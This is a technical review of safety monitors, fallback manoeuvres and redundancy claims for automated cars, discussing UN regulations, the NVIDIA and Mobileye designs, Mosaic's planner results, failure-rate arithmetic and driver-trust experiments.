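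### When the fallback is too weak

An alarm can trigger the right response and still fail to prevent harm. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a simple motorway simulator. They gave a car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Their monitor predicted the outcome of each command several steps ahead. If the predicted outcome broke a safety limit or made the trip impossible to complete, the monitor replaced the command with a fallback that kept the car in its lane and slowed it down.

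The monitor raised the share of successful trips from 44% to 73% over 108 simulated drives. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 of the remaining failures. The fallback came on in all 30 but did not prevent the failure. Of these, 24 involved a breach of basic driving safety, and 21 happened in dense traffic, where slowing down in the same lane may leave the car with few ways out.

They conclude that the main weakness was the fallback rather than the detection. That seems right for most of the failures, but in 9 of the 30 the monitor detected the problem late or not at all, so even a better fallback might have started too late. The analysis also leaves out the trips that the fallback helped to save, so the figure of 30 out of 30 does not mean that the fallback always fails.

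Predicting further ahead made the fallback more useful because the car responded earlier, when it had more options. With predictions one step ahead, the car used the fallback about 17 times per trip and completed 52% of its trips. With predictions four steps ahead, it used the fallback about 5 times per trip and completed 72%.

A car can also look for a better plan instead of just slowing down. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a separate checking system to existing driving models. The system builds its own picture of the scene and tests each planned trajectory for problems such as collisions or leaving the road. If they all fail, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, passing the obstacle or reversing. The system tests the new trajectory against the same rules, and if it fails, the model tries again.

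In simulated drives through unusual situations, this improved all three driving models tested and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some runs, the car avoided a collision but ended up stopped because the system found no acceptable way to continue. Stopping is usually better than a collision, but on a real road it creates a problem for the traffic behind.

Another approach is to keep a fallback available at all times. A planner can reject any trajectory from which the car could no longer stop or pull over safely, even if the trajectory itself looks safe. *AutoAgent0* cites an earlier system, Fallback-Safe MPC, that plans this way. The drawback is that the car drives more cautiously even when nothing is wrong.

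### Handing over or stopping automatically

A human can sometimes settle a disagreement that the car cannot, for example by seeing that a dark patch ahead is a shadow and driving on. But they need time to look, and they may be asleep or misjudge the scene. An automatic fallback, such as stopping the car, starts almost at once and does not depend on anyone's attention. However, it may rely on the same faulty sensors that caused the alarm, and it can leave the car in a dangerous place.

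The danger of stopping depends partly on how hard the car brakes. Suppose a car at 108 km/h begins to brake, and a driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the first car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the second driver needs a gap of about 11 metres to avoid a collision, because braking harder than the first car makes up for the late reaction. If the first car also brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the gap has to be 45 metres.

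From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB report does not state how many of these collisions followed unexpected braking.

A stopped car is still at risk, and it is a dangerous obstacle to other traffic if it is in a fast lane, just beyond a bend or in fog. Pulling over is safer if there is a hard shoulder, but changing lanes requires reliable information about the traffic beside and behind the car. If the alarm arose because that information is unreliable, stopping in the lane may be less dangerous.

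Slowing down early is often a good compromise. Suppose the hazard is 300 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, so it would reach it in 10 seconds. If the car slows gently to 20 metres per second over the first 5 seconds, it arrives after almost 14 seconds, which gives the driver nearly 4 more seconds. The distance needed for a hard stop also falls from 64 to 29 metres. If the alarm was false, the car has lost only a few seconds.

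### Current rules for Level 3 and Level 2

UN Regulation 157 combines a takeover request with an automatic fallback. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision (Level 3) and has been in force since 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). The amended 2023 version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic.

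When the system detects a failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation, it must immediately ask the driver to take over. The request starts with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, and intensifies within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a fallback called a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally at least 10 seconds after the request. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

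If nobody takes over, the system whose plan triggered the alarm has to keep driving safely for at least 10 seconds. The car is allowed to slow down during this time, but not to stop unless the situation requires it. At 130 km/h, it could travel 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking.

The car does not have to wait for the driver in two exceptional cases. It may start the fallback immediately after a severe failure, defined as a very rare fault in an essential component, such as an electronic control unit. A disagreement between two plans would probably not qualify by itself. If a collision is imminent and gentle braking cannot prevent it, the car must immediately carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary.

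The car should stop in the safest place it can reach. To be allowed to drive faster than 60 km/h, it must be able to change lanes during the fallback, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. If changing lanes would be unsafe, it stops in its own lane.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car warns the driver, and requests a takeover if the warning lasts 15 seconds. A driver who fell asleep could therefore go up to 45 seconds without a takeover request. When the driver responds, the car must confirm that they are holding the wheel and showing signs of attention, such as looking at the road. Sun and colleagues consider these signs weak evidence of a safe takeover. As a safeguard, emergency braking must remain available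 after the handover.

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises (Level 2). When such a system detects a failure that affects safety, it must inform the driver and end its assistance safely, gradually if possible. The regulation sets no fixed waiting time for this, but the manufacturer must show that the driver can keep control, allowing for their reaction time.

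It does set deadlines for dealing with an inattentive driver. The original United Nations text gives these time limits for a driver who keeps looking away while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Made the request more insistent, with a sound or vibration |
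| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begun an automatic safe stop |

The operator in Tempe looked down for about 5 seconds. Under these limits, the first request could have come as late as one second before the crash. The regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, which might have produced an earlier warning. It does not allow the assistance system to switch off emergency braking, which Uber's design did.

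A first series of amendments has been in force since 26 September 2025 (United Nations, *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2025, Spanish edition), so manufacturers need to check the timings against the amended text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to let the system start manoeuvres on its own off motorways and to improve the monitoring of inattentive drivers. Another proposal from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would allow cars to travel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads without asking the driver to hold the wheel.

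### The 2026 regulation on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted a broader regulation for cars that drive without a human fallback, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must show in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A developer who uses a disagreement alarm to trigger a fallback would presumably have to include evidence that the alarm comes early enough and that the fallback works.

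GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as Regulation 185, covering passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a parallel document, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The fallback requirements in Regulation 185 changed between the April draft and the final version in June, so a developer who based a fallback design on the draft has to check the design against the final version.

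## Claiming a second system as safety redundancy

A manufacturer writing the safety case for a car with two driving systems may want to count the second as redundancy, meaning that the car stays safe if the first fails. This is a stronger claim than that disagreement between the systems is a useful warning. To support it, the manufacturer needs something that can take over, a rule for choosing between the two systems, and evidence that they rarely fail together.

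### Detecting trouble and driving to safety

A monitor may detect a bad plan without being able to produce a better one. The second network in the Tesla experiment, for example, could not have braked. After a correct alarm, a car with such a monitor still depends on the driver or on the system that made the mistake.

TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes an architecture by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz that divides automated driving among four separate systems. A primary system drives, a monitoring system checks it, a fallback system can drive the car to safety, and a decision system chooses between the primary and the fallback.

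Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, combine the monitor and the fallback in a "safety supervisor" that is simpler than the main system. The supervisor does not have to finish the journey, but it needs several manoeuvres to choose from, because stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel could be dangerous. To choose between them, it needs information about where the road and the other vehicles are.

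They also explain why running a second copy of the main system is not enough. A copy may keep the car going when one computer breaks, but it is as hard to prove safe as the original and may fail for the same reasons. If the designer makes the second system different, the two will sometimes disagree, and the car needs a way to choose between them.

### Four rules for settling a disagreement

The simplest case is a yes/no decision about braking. Suppose each system misses 1% of real obstacles and reports an obstacle in 1% of clear scenes, and all errors are independent.

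| Rule | Obstacles missed | Clear scenes with braking |
|---|---|---|
| One system decides | 1% | 1% |
| Brake if either of two systems reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Brake only if both report one | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Brake if two out of three report one | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Following the more cautious plan corresponds to the second row, which misses very little but nearly doubles the needless braking. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* treats needless braking as mainly a matter of comfort if other drivers keep a safe distance. Many drivers don't keep that distance, so a radar that mistakes a metal plate in the road for an obstacle could cause a rear-end collision.

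It can also be unclear which plan is more cautious. Suppose a crate falls onto the road 55 metres ahead of a car travelling at 108 km/h, and the next lane is empty. One system plans to brake and the other to change lanes. Even if the car braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it would still hit the crate at about 41 km/h, although braking looks like the more cautious plan.

Another rule gives a veto to a checker simple enough for engineers to verify. Similarly, a controller based on the older 747 keeps the Boeing 777 within limits that its more complex main controller might exceed. Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* that this is harder in a car because the difficult part is interpreting the sensor data. They want a checker to be verifiable, honest (it intervenes only when necessary) and sound (it prevents collisions across a wide range of conditions), and conclude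 that a conventional checker cannot be all three.

Their example is a checker that counts nearby lidar reflections in falling snow. If it brakes only when at least 10% of the reflections are close, it may miss a motorcycle that produces fewer. With a lower threshold, it may brake for snowflakes on an empty road. Software that filters out the snow would help, but could make the checker too complex to verify.

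Chow and colleagues propose that the main system filter the sensor readings and submit those that support its plan. Each reading carries a digital signature from the sensor, so the main system cannot invent readings. The checker tests only whether the submitted readings cover the lane ahead densely enough to rule out an obstacle. The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti to simulate snow. The approach still relies on the sensors working correctly.

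A two-out-of-three vote balances misses and false alarms well, but it needs a third system and fails when two systems make the same error. In thick fog, a camera and a lidar might both miss a stopped car and outvote the radar that detected it. A vote may also produce no majority, since three planners can easily propose three different paths.

Leaving the decision to a human works only if there is time. Chow and colleagues also warn that people's attention declines when they supervise automation. Even an attentive person can choose wrongly. In the same fog, the radar could correctly trigger the brakes, but a driver who sees only an empty road could override them by pressing the accelerator.

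### What NVIDIA and Mobileye disclose

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA uses an end-to-end AI system for the main driving task and runs a "parallel classical safety stack" beside it. A stack is a complete set of driving software.

A diagram in NVIDIA's (2025) product brief for its Halos safety system gives the best indication of how the two stacks interact. It shows a modular stack with perception, prediction and planning, an end-to-end model, and a set of "safety guardrails". The car's controls receive either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". The modular stack therefore seems able to drive the car as well as check the end-to-end model, and the guardrails seem to select which plan the car follows. The brief does not specify what the guardrails test.

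Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components of the company's full driving stack. This evaluator may choose between the two systems, but the article does not explain how it works.

In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani cites the CLA's award from the crash-testing organisation Euro NCAP and outside safety assessments. These are evidence about the car's crash protection and driver assistance, and about NVIDIA's engineering, but they do not measure how often the two stacks make the same mistake. The CLA's system is Level 2, so a supervising driver remains responsible if both stacks are wrong.

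In *True Redundancy*, Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, describes two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. Each has also driven a development car without the other, which is good evidence that either can do more than raise an alarm.

Mobileye describes a scheme for choosing between plans called Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The Primary and the Fallback each produce a trajectory, and the Guardian checks whether the Primary's is safe. If it is, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the Fallback's trajectory. For a yes/no decision, this gives the same result as a two-out-of-three vote. Unlike a vote, it also works for decisions with many possible answers, such as where the lane runs.

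The car ends up with a bad plan in three situations:

- The Primary's plan is bad and the Guardian accepts it.
- The Guardian correctly rejects the Primary's plan, but the Fallback's plan is also bad.
- The Guardian wrongly rejects a good plan, and the Fallback's plan is bad.

The scheme fails only if at least two of its three systems fail, so its strength depends on how often pairs of them fail together. In Mobileye's description, the Guardian does not check the Fallback's plan, so the car would follow that plan even if it were worse than the one the Guardian had rejected.

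| | NVIDIA in the CLA | Mobileye |
|---|---|---|
| Second system | Classical stack beside an end-to-end one | Radar and lidar subsystem beside a camera one |
| Ability to drive | Fallback plan shown in a diagram | Demonstrated in a development car |
| Rule for choosing | Guardrails pass a validated plan or a fallback plan | The Guardian accepts or rejects the Primary's plan |
| Missing from these descriptions | The guardrails' tests and which sensors the stacks share | The Guardian's limits for accepting a plan |

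In these descriptions, neither company gives a rate of disagreement, a count of fallback takeovers, or a measured rate of joint failure. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much safety the second system adds.

### Mosaic, an open example

In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) published results and code for a system that chooses between a learned and a rule-based planner. The learned planner is an extended version of FlowDrive, which generates varied trajectories. The rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, creates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions, then picks the best.

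At each step, a shared verifier predicts where other road users will be if they keep their current speed and direction. It rejects a trajectory if the car would cause a collision within 2 seconds. Mosaic then scores the trajectories that pass:

S = collision × road × direction × progress gate × (5 × progress + 7 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 14

Every term lies between 0 and 1. The first three measure whether the car avoids causing a collision, stays on the drivable area and travels in the right direction. Because the formula multiplies them, the whole score is zero if any one of them is zero. The progress gate lowers the score of a plan that barely moves the car. The car follows the trajectory with the higher score, or the learned planner's if the scores are equal. If the verifier rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared.

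Le Large and colleagues tested this in 1,118 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. In the simulations, surrounding vehicles react to the car. The maximum score is 100.

| Configuration | Score | Collisions caused | Scenarios scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original safety check | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive with its original safety check | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
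| Both planners, no verifier | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's verifier and stop | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive with Mosaic's verifier and stop | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Full Mosaic | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The second planner improved the driving but did not reduce collisions. With the new verifier and emergency stop, a single planner caused 15 or 17 collisions, depending on which one was used, and the two together caused 16. A developer who compared only the original planners with full Mosaic might credit redundancy for a drop in collisions that came from better checking and harder braking.

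The harder braking matters because the verifier checks only the next 2 seconds. A car approaching a stationary object at a steady speed v starts braking at a distance of 2v. At deceleration a, it needs a distance of v² ÷ (2a) to stop, so it stops in time only if v is at most 4a. Ignoring any delay, the original planners' braking of 4.05 metres per second squared is enough up to about 58 km/h, and Mosaic's is enough up to about 115 km/h.

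The second planner helped most in unusual situations. On interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios, Mosaic scored 54.10, compared with 44.05 for FlowDrive and 42.68 for PDM-Closed. In ten scenarios with crashed cars in the way, Mosaic scored 29.80, while each planner alone scored zero. Switching between planners sometimes lowered scores, though. In 4 of the 14 nuPlan scenario types, Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points below the better single planner.

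Le Large and colleagues also report how often the planners failed verification together, a figure missing for the production designs. PDM-Closed failed in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive in 0.37%. If these failures were independent, both planners would have failed together in about 3 of the 166,806 steps. They failed together in 197, about 70 times as many, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.29. In about a third of the steps where FlowDrive's plan failed, PDM-Closed provided no acceptable alternative.

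Some of this overlap may come from the test. It counts consecutive steps in one difficult scene separately, and the verifier may reject two good plans because of one bad prediction. But the planners are also less independent than the labels "rule-based" and "learned" suggest, because both receive the same recorded list of objects. A pedestrian missing from that list would be missing for both. The verifier predicts other vehicles' movements by the same method as PDM-Closed, so it can overlook the same dangers.

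Of the 16 remaining collisions, Le Large and colleagues attribute four to the limits of that prediction method and to errors in the recorded objects. They attribute the other 12 to faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin just before an unavoidable crash.

The emergency stop skips verification because the car has no other fallback. It also follows a straight line, even on a bend. From 72 km/h, the car needs 25 metres to stop. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, it would end up about 1.6 metres to the side of its original path, enough to cross a lane marking.

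### What the safety case has to show

Chow and colleagues describe a safety case as a chain of links, each needing its own justification. A safety case is an alternative to relying on road tests alone. They cite an estimate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers.

The safety argument for a car with two systems depends partly on the claim that they are separate. Andreas Nagler, an engineer at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, told Porsche that each system needs its own hardware, software and data sources. The table gives examples of problems that can arise when two systems share something, and of evidence that could rule them out.

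| Shared part | How both systems could fail | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Mud covers a camera that both use | Each system drives safely with the other's sensors off |
| Power | A fuse blows | The second system keeps working when engineers cut the first one's supply |
| Computing | A chip overheats or the operating system crashes | A deliberate fault in one computer leaves the other running |
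| Data | Both learned from recordings without pedestrians away from crosswalks, or both use an outdated map | Separate data sources and counts of joint errors |
| Decision logic | A bug selects the rejected plan | Simple, verified code and a test of every possible switch |

The last row is easy to overlook, but two fully separate driving systems still depend on whatever chooses between them. Törngren and colleagues therefore want no single point of failure, and warn that connecting two systems can create new ways to fail. The conflict between Uber's and Volvo's systems in the Tempe car was an example.

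The redundancy claim also depends on the fallback working when the car needs it. A fallback that rarely runs can break without anyone noticing. If a fault disables it λ times an hour on average and the car tests it every τ hours, it is out of order for about λτ ÷ 2 of the time. With one fault per 10,000 hours, that is 1.5% of the time if the car tests it every 300 hours, and 0.005% if the car tests it every hour. When a test fails, the car no longer has redundancy, and Törngren and colleagues recommend that it move to a safe stop even if the main system is working.

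The safety case also needs a count of joint failures, like the one Le Large and colleagues made. Törngren and colleagues note that the US aviation guideline DO-178B discourages engineers from relying mainly on N-version programming because its benefit is hard to quantify.

A low crash rate would not complete the argument either. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require that the system fail no more often than human drivers crash and that it eliminate unreasonable risks, with the company stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable. A car could crash less often than human drivers overall and still regularly fail in a situation that any careful driver would handle.

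### What the standards ask for

Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization cover different causes of a bad plan.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, including random hardware faults and systematic faults such as software bugs. Developers must identify the hazards a malfunction could cause and rate the risk of each on a scale of automotive safety integrity levels, which run from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements. Two different systems count as redundancy only if they are sufficiently independent. Törngren and colleagues explain that a monitor that enforces safe limits can allow the main system a lower rating, which shifts much of the burden of proof to the monitor.

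ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. The developer must look for conditions that trigger these hazards, test both known and unfamiliar situations, and show that no unreasonable risk remains. At a 2025 presentation covered in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Mobileye applied this standard to errors that are easy to reproduce on a test track, such as failing to recognise a baby lying on the road. The company relies on redundancy for rare errors that are hard to predict.

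The 2024 specification **ISO/PAS 8800** extends this work to AI components. Developers who follow it have to set safety requirements for the component, control the quality of the training and test data, argue from evidence that the remaining errors are acceptable, and keep monitoring the component after release.

ISO 26262 applies if a broken chip makes two stacks disagree. ISO 21448 applies if both stacks miss a pedestrian in fog while all the hardware works, and ISO/PAS 8800 is also relevant if the cause is a gap in the training data. A certificate for one standard therefore covers only part of the redundancy claim. For example, NVIDIA's DriveOS 6.0 meets ISO 26262 requirements at level D, but an operating system that works perfectly can still run a model that plans a bad path.

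### Multiplying failure rates

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* multiplies hours between failures as well as probabilities. It takes a camera system and a radar-lidar system that each have one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours and concludes that they would fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times its target of 10 million. Mobileye likewise calculates the chance of missing an object by multiplying the two subsystems' chances of missing it. The company therefore claims that it can validate each subsystem with tens of thousands of hours of data, whereas a combined system would need hundreds of millions.

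Even if the failures are independent, the calculation in hours is flawed because its result depends on the unit of time. Ten thousand hours is 600,000 minutes. Multiplying 600,000 by itself gives 360 billion minutes, or 6 billion hours, which is 60 times the paper's result for the same two systems.

How often both systems are faulty at once depends partly on how long each failure lasts. If each system fails λ times an hour and stays faulty for d hours, independent failures overlap about 2λ²d times an hour. At one failure per 10,000 hours, faults that last an hour overlap once in about 50 million hours. Faults that last ten hours, as an unnoticed calibration error might, overlap once in 5 million hours, which misses the target.

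The larger problem is correlation between the two systems' failures. To meet the target of 10 million hours, no more than one in 1,000 of the camera system's failures may coincide with a failure of the other system. For Mosaic's planners, the figure was about one in three. Systems with different sensors should fail together much less often than two planners that share a list of objects, but the multiplication doesn't show whether they do so 300 times less often.

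Proving on the road that the two systems fail independently would take as long as testing the whole car. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 camera-system failures coincide with a failure of the second system, the developer would have to observe about 3,000 camera-system failures without the second system failing at the same time. At one camera-system failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours. Testing the complete car against the 10-million-hour target would also take about 30 million hours without a failure. Validating the systems separately therefore saves driving only if the developer assumes, without testing, that their failures are independent.

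The assumption may still be reasonable if other evidence supports it. A developer can test both systems in the hardest conditions and look for shared parts in the design. The safety case should then use the joint failure rate this evidence supports, with a margin for uncertainty, instead of the product of the two systems' failure rates.

### The model's own explanation

By these standards, a VLA model's stated reasoning is weak redundancy. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, the explanation comes from the same 32-billion-parameter component that interprets the camera images for the planner. If that component overlooks a cyclist, the explanation will probably omit the cyclist and the trajectory may run straight through them, with no mismatch between the explanation and the trajectory.

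NVIDIA suggests checking whether the trajectory agrees with a "meta-action", a short label such as "yield" or "stop" that the model can also produce. The label has the same weakness because it comes from the same model and images. In a car, the trajectory, the explanation and the label would normally also share a computer and a power supply. If the trajectory is bad, neither the explanation nor the label can steer the car to the side of the road.

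The comparison can still expose errors that arise after the shared part, so a developer could reasonably claim it as a check on how the model carries out its decisions. It protects much less against misreading the scene, because catching that kind of error requires information from outside the model. In *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA pairs Alpamayo with independent safety checks.

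## Testing whether warnings improve safety and trust

A warning prevents harm only if the car or the driver responds to it, and the response is better than what they would have done without the warning. Evidence for this comes at four levels.

| Level | What researchers do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | Compare alarms with labelled trouble in recordings | Whether anyone could have used the alarm |
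| 2. Simulated response | Let the alarm change what a simulated car does | Whether it works with real sensors, traffic and people |
| 3. Driver response | Measure what people do in a driving simulator | Whether they do the same after weeks in their own car |
| 4. Road outcomes | Count crashes or near misses with and without the alarm | Whether the result holds for other cars and later software |

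Most work on disagreement has tested whether it predicts failures, without testing the effect of warnings. Fridman and colleagues compared differences in steering with recorded disengagements, Yu and colleagues compared mismatches with human labels, and Grewal and colleagues compared the spread of an ensemble with recorded simulator failures. Hecker and colleagues calculated how many failures a human would avoid, but no human took over. *MarMot* (2023) tested a monitor on a small physical vehicle and in a simulator, but only to predict failures. It leaves slowing the vehicle after an alarm to future work.

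At level 2, Wintel and colleagues used disagreement to trigger braking in a simulated car, but this had little effect on collisions. *AutoAgent0* also changes how the car drives, but in response to failed safety checks rather than disagreement. The level 3 experiments tested related displays and warnings. None of these studies reaches level 4. Fridman and colleagues showed disagreements to a Tesla driver in real traffic, but only as a demonstration.

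### Letting disagreement change the driving

Disagreement can influence the choice of plan directly, without an alarm. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several copies of a network that estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given plan. If the copies' estimates for a plan vary widely, the scene is probably unfamiliar. The most cautious version of their planner gives each plan the score

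S(y) = min(log q₁(y), log q₂(y), …, log q_K(y))

where q₁(y) is the likelihood that copy 1 assigns to plan y, and K is the number of copies. The car follows the plan with the highest S. The invented scores below, out of 10, show the effect.

| Plan | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Keep speed | 2 | 10 | 7 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Slow down | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

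Overtaking ranks first by average score, although copy 3 gives it a very low probability of being what an expert would do. If the options are ranked by their lowest score instead, slowing down comes first, even though it isn't the top-scoring option for any copy, because none of them gives it a very low score.

On recorded drives in Boston, the path predicted using this rule ended 7.45 metres from the real endpoint, compared with 8.22 metres for a similar planner with one model. The rule also beat the other methods in a set of unfamiliar simulated scenes. But because it relies on each plan's lowest score, it can't catch a bad plan that every copy scores highly. In another version, an expert driver helps when the copies disagree too much, but a simulation can't show whether a distracted person would respond in time.

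Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, tested a more conventional response, in which an alarm replaces the plan with a safer one. Their planner gives a score to each of 8,192 possible trajectories. To measure how undecided it is, they group 100 of these into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, add up the scores in each group and calculate the entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅)

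Here p₁ to p₅ are the five groups' shares of the total score. H is 0 if one direction has the whole score and about 1.61 if all five have equal shares. The alarm threshold is 0.8, about half the maximum. After an alarm, the car takes the nearest of 20 standard trajectories that score well on average across many scenes.

The researchers compared this with another use of the same signal, in which the software slightly adjusts the planner during the drive to reduce its uncertainty. All scores are out of 100.

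| Measure | No response | Standard trajectory | Adjusted planner | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 97.8 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Progress | 86.5 | 8.2 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
| Overall | 90.3 | 64.2 | 92.6 | 94.8 |

The standard trajectories made the car safer mostly by keeping it almost still, but the size of this effect is doubtful. In a separate test of the alarm, 15.6% of plans were failures, and the alarm detected 62.8% of them and classified 73.6% of all plans correctly. These rates imply an alarm on about 30% of plans. Even if the car had stood still after every alarm, the other 70% would have kept the progress score above 56. The average overall score also could not be 90.3 if 15.6% of plans failed, because the researchers define a failure as an overall score of zero. The two tests may have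 used different settings.

Adjusting the planner kept the progress and most of the safety gain. But the adjustment works by reducing disagreement, so it can't correct a wrong plan when the model is confident in it, and Sima and colleagues show such a case. The test also scored each four-second plan separately, without letting the car drive on, so it falls between levels 1 and 2.

Handing control to a second planner can greatly reduce collisions if that planner has good information. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) simulated junctions where another vehicle, sometimes an emergency vehicle, ran a red light. A conventional planner took over when the learned planner's path had too high a risk score, which reduced collisions by 89%. The score was based on nearby objects, lane markings and right of way, not on a comparison of two plans.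 The simulator supplied other vehicles' exact speeds and lanes, which a real car has to estimate.

Even a good second driver cannot help if it is triggered too late. In *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025), a risk score determined when an automated copilot should correct a human driver. The system failed in 7% of simulated tests and 13% of physical ones. The main cause in simulation was that the score crossed the threshold too late for the copilot to recover on sharp bends.

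### What drivers do with a view of the car's plan

When a driver supervises the car, the response also depends on what the driver notices. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulator with a Level 2 system. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and the car never gave a warning. Some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw its planned path, some saw both and some saw neither.

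| Display | Trust, compared with no display | Awareness of the situation, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | No clear change | 0.61 points higher |
| Planned path | 15.5 points higher | No clear change |
| Boxes and path | 20.8 points higher | No clear change |

Trust ratings in the experiment ranged from 0 to 91 and awareness ratings from 2.3 to 7. The trust results are imprecise because only 12 drivers used each display, and showing the path could plausibly have raised trust by 2 to 29 points.

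The combined display lets drivers find a mismatch themselves, although it does not alert them to disagreement. For example, if the planned path runs through a pedestrian who has no box, the car has probably not detected that person.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed, and the type of display had no statistically significant effect on this by itself. The experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it may have missed a real benefit. Drivers with better awareness were more likely to take over, and Wang and colleagues suggest that displays could help by improving awareness. Road conditions had clearer effects, with drivers taking over about 0.6 seconds later at night and 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was hidden at first.

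The simulator recorded a takeover and paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10%. The results therefore show whether drivers reacted in time to steer or brake, but not whether they would have avoided the collision.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when a driver's reliance on the car matches the car's reliability. A driver with calibrated trust lets the car drive where it drives well, and watches closely or takes over where it does not. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers who saw the car's planned path trusted it more, even though the car failed in the same six ways for every group and so was no more reliable for them.

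Higher trust can make supervision worse. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, found that drivers who trusted the automation more monitored it less attentively. The invented results below show how a questionnaire could hide this problem. Drivers in each group meet 100 situations, and the car fails in 10 of them.

| | Without a display | With a display |
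|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (of 100) | 50 | 70 |
| Failures the driver catches (of 10) | 8 | 6 |
| Unnecessary takeovers (of 90) | 9 | 3 |

The display makes drivers more comfortable and spares them six unnecessary takeovers, but they miss two more failures. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious those failures are, which the trust rating doesn't measure.

Feng argues for measuring trust, actual use, understanding and readiness to drive separately. Feng cites research in which passengers rated a car favourably while trying to get around its adherence to speed limits. Drivers may also feel better informed about a takeover without being more aware of the situation.

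Displaying the car's confidence carries a similar risk. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), 26 people in virtual reality acted as pedestrians facing an automated car that displayed its confidence level. They viewed the car more positively when the displayed confidence was higher. The experiment did not involve drivers, but it suggests that people could trust a car too much if the displayed confidence is too high.

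### After false alarms and misses

Drivers who have heard many false alarms may respond more slowly to the next real one, and drivers whose car has missed hazards have reason to watch the road even when no alarm sounds. An experiment can measure these effects only if participants have the chance to ignore an alarm.

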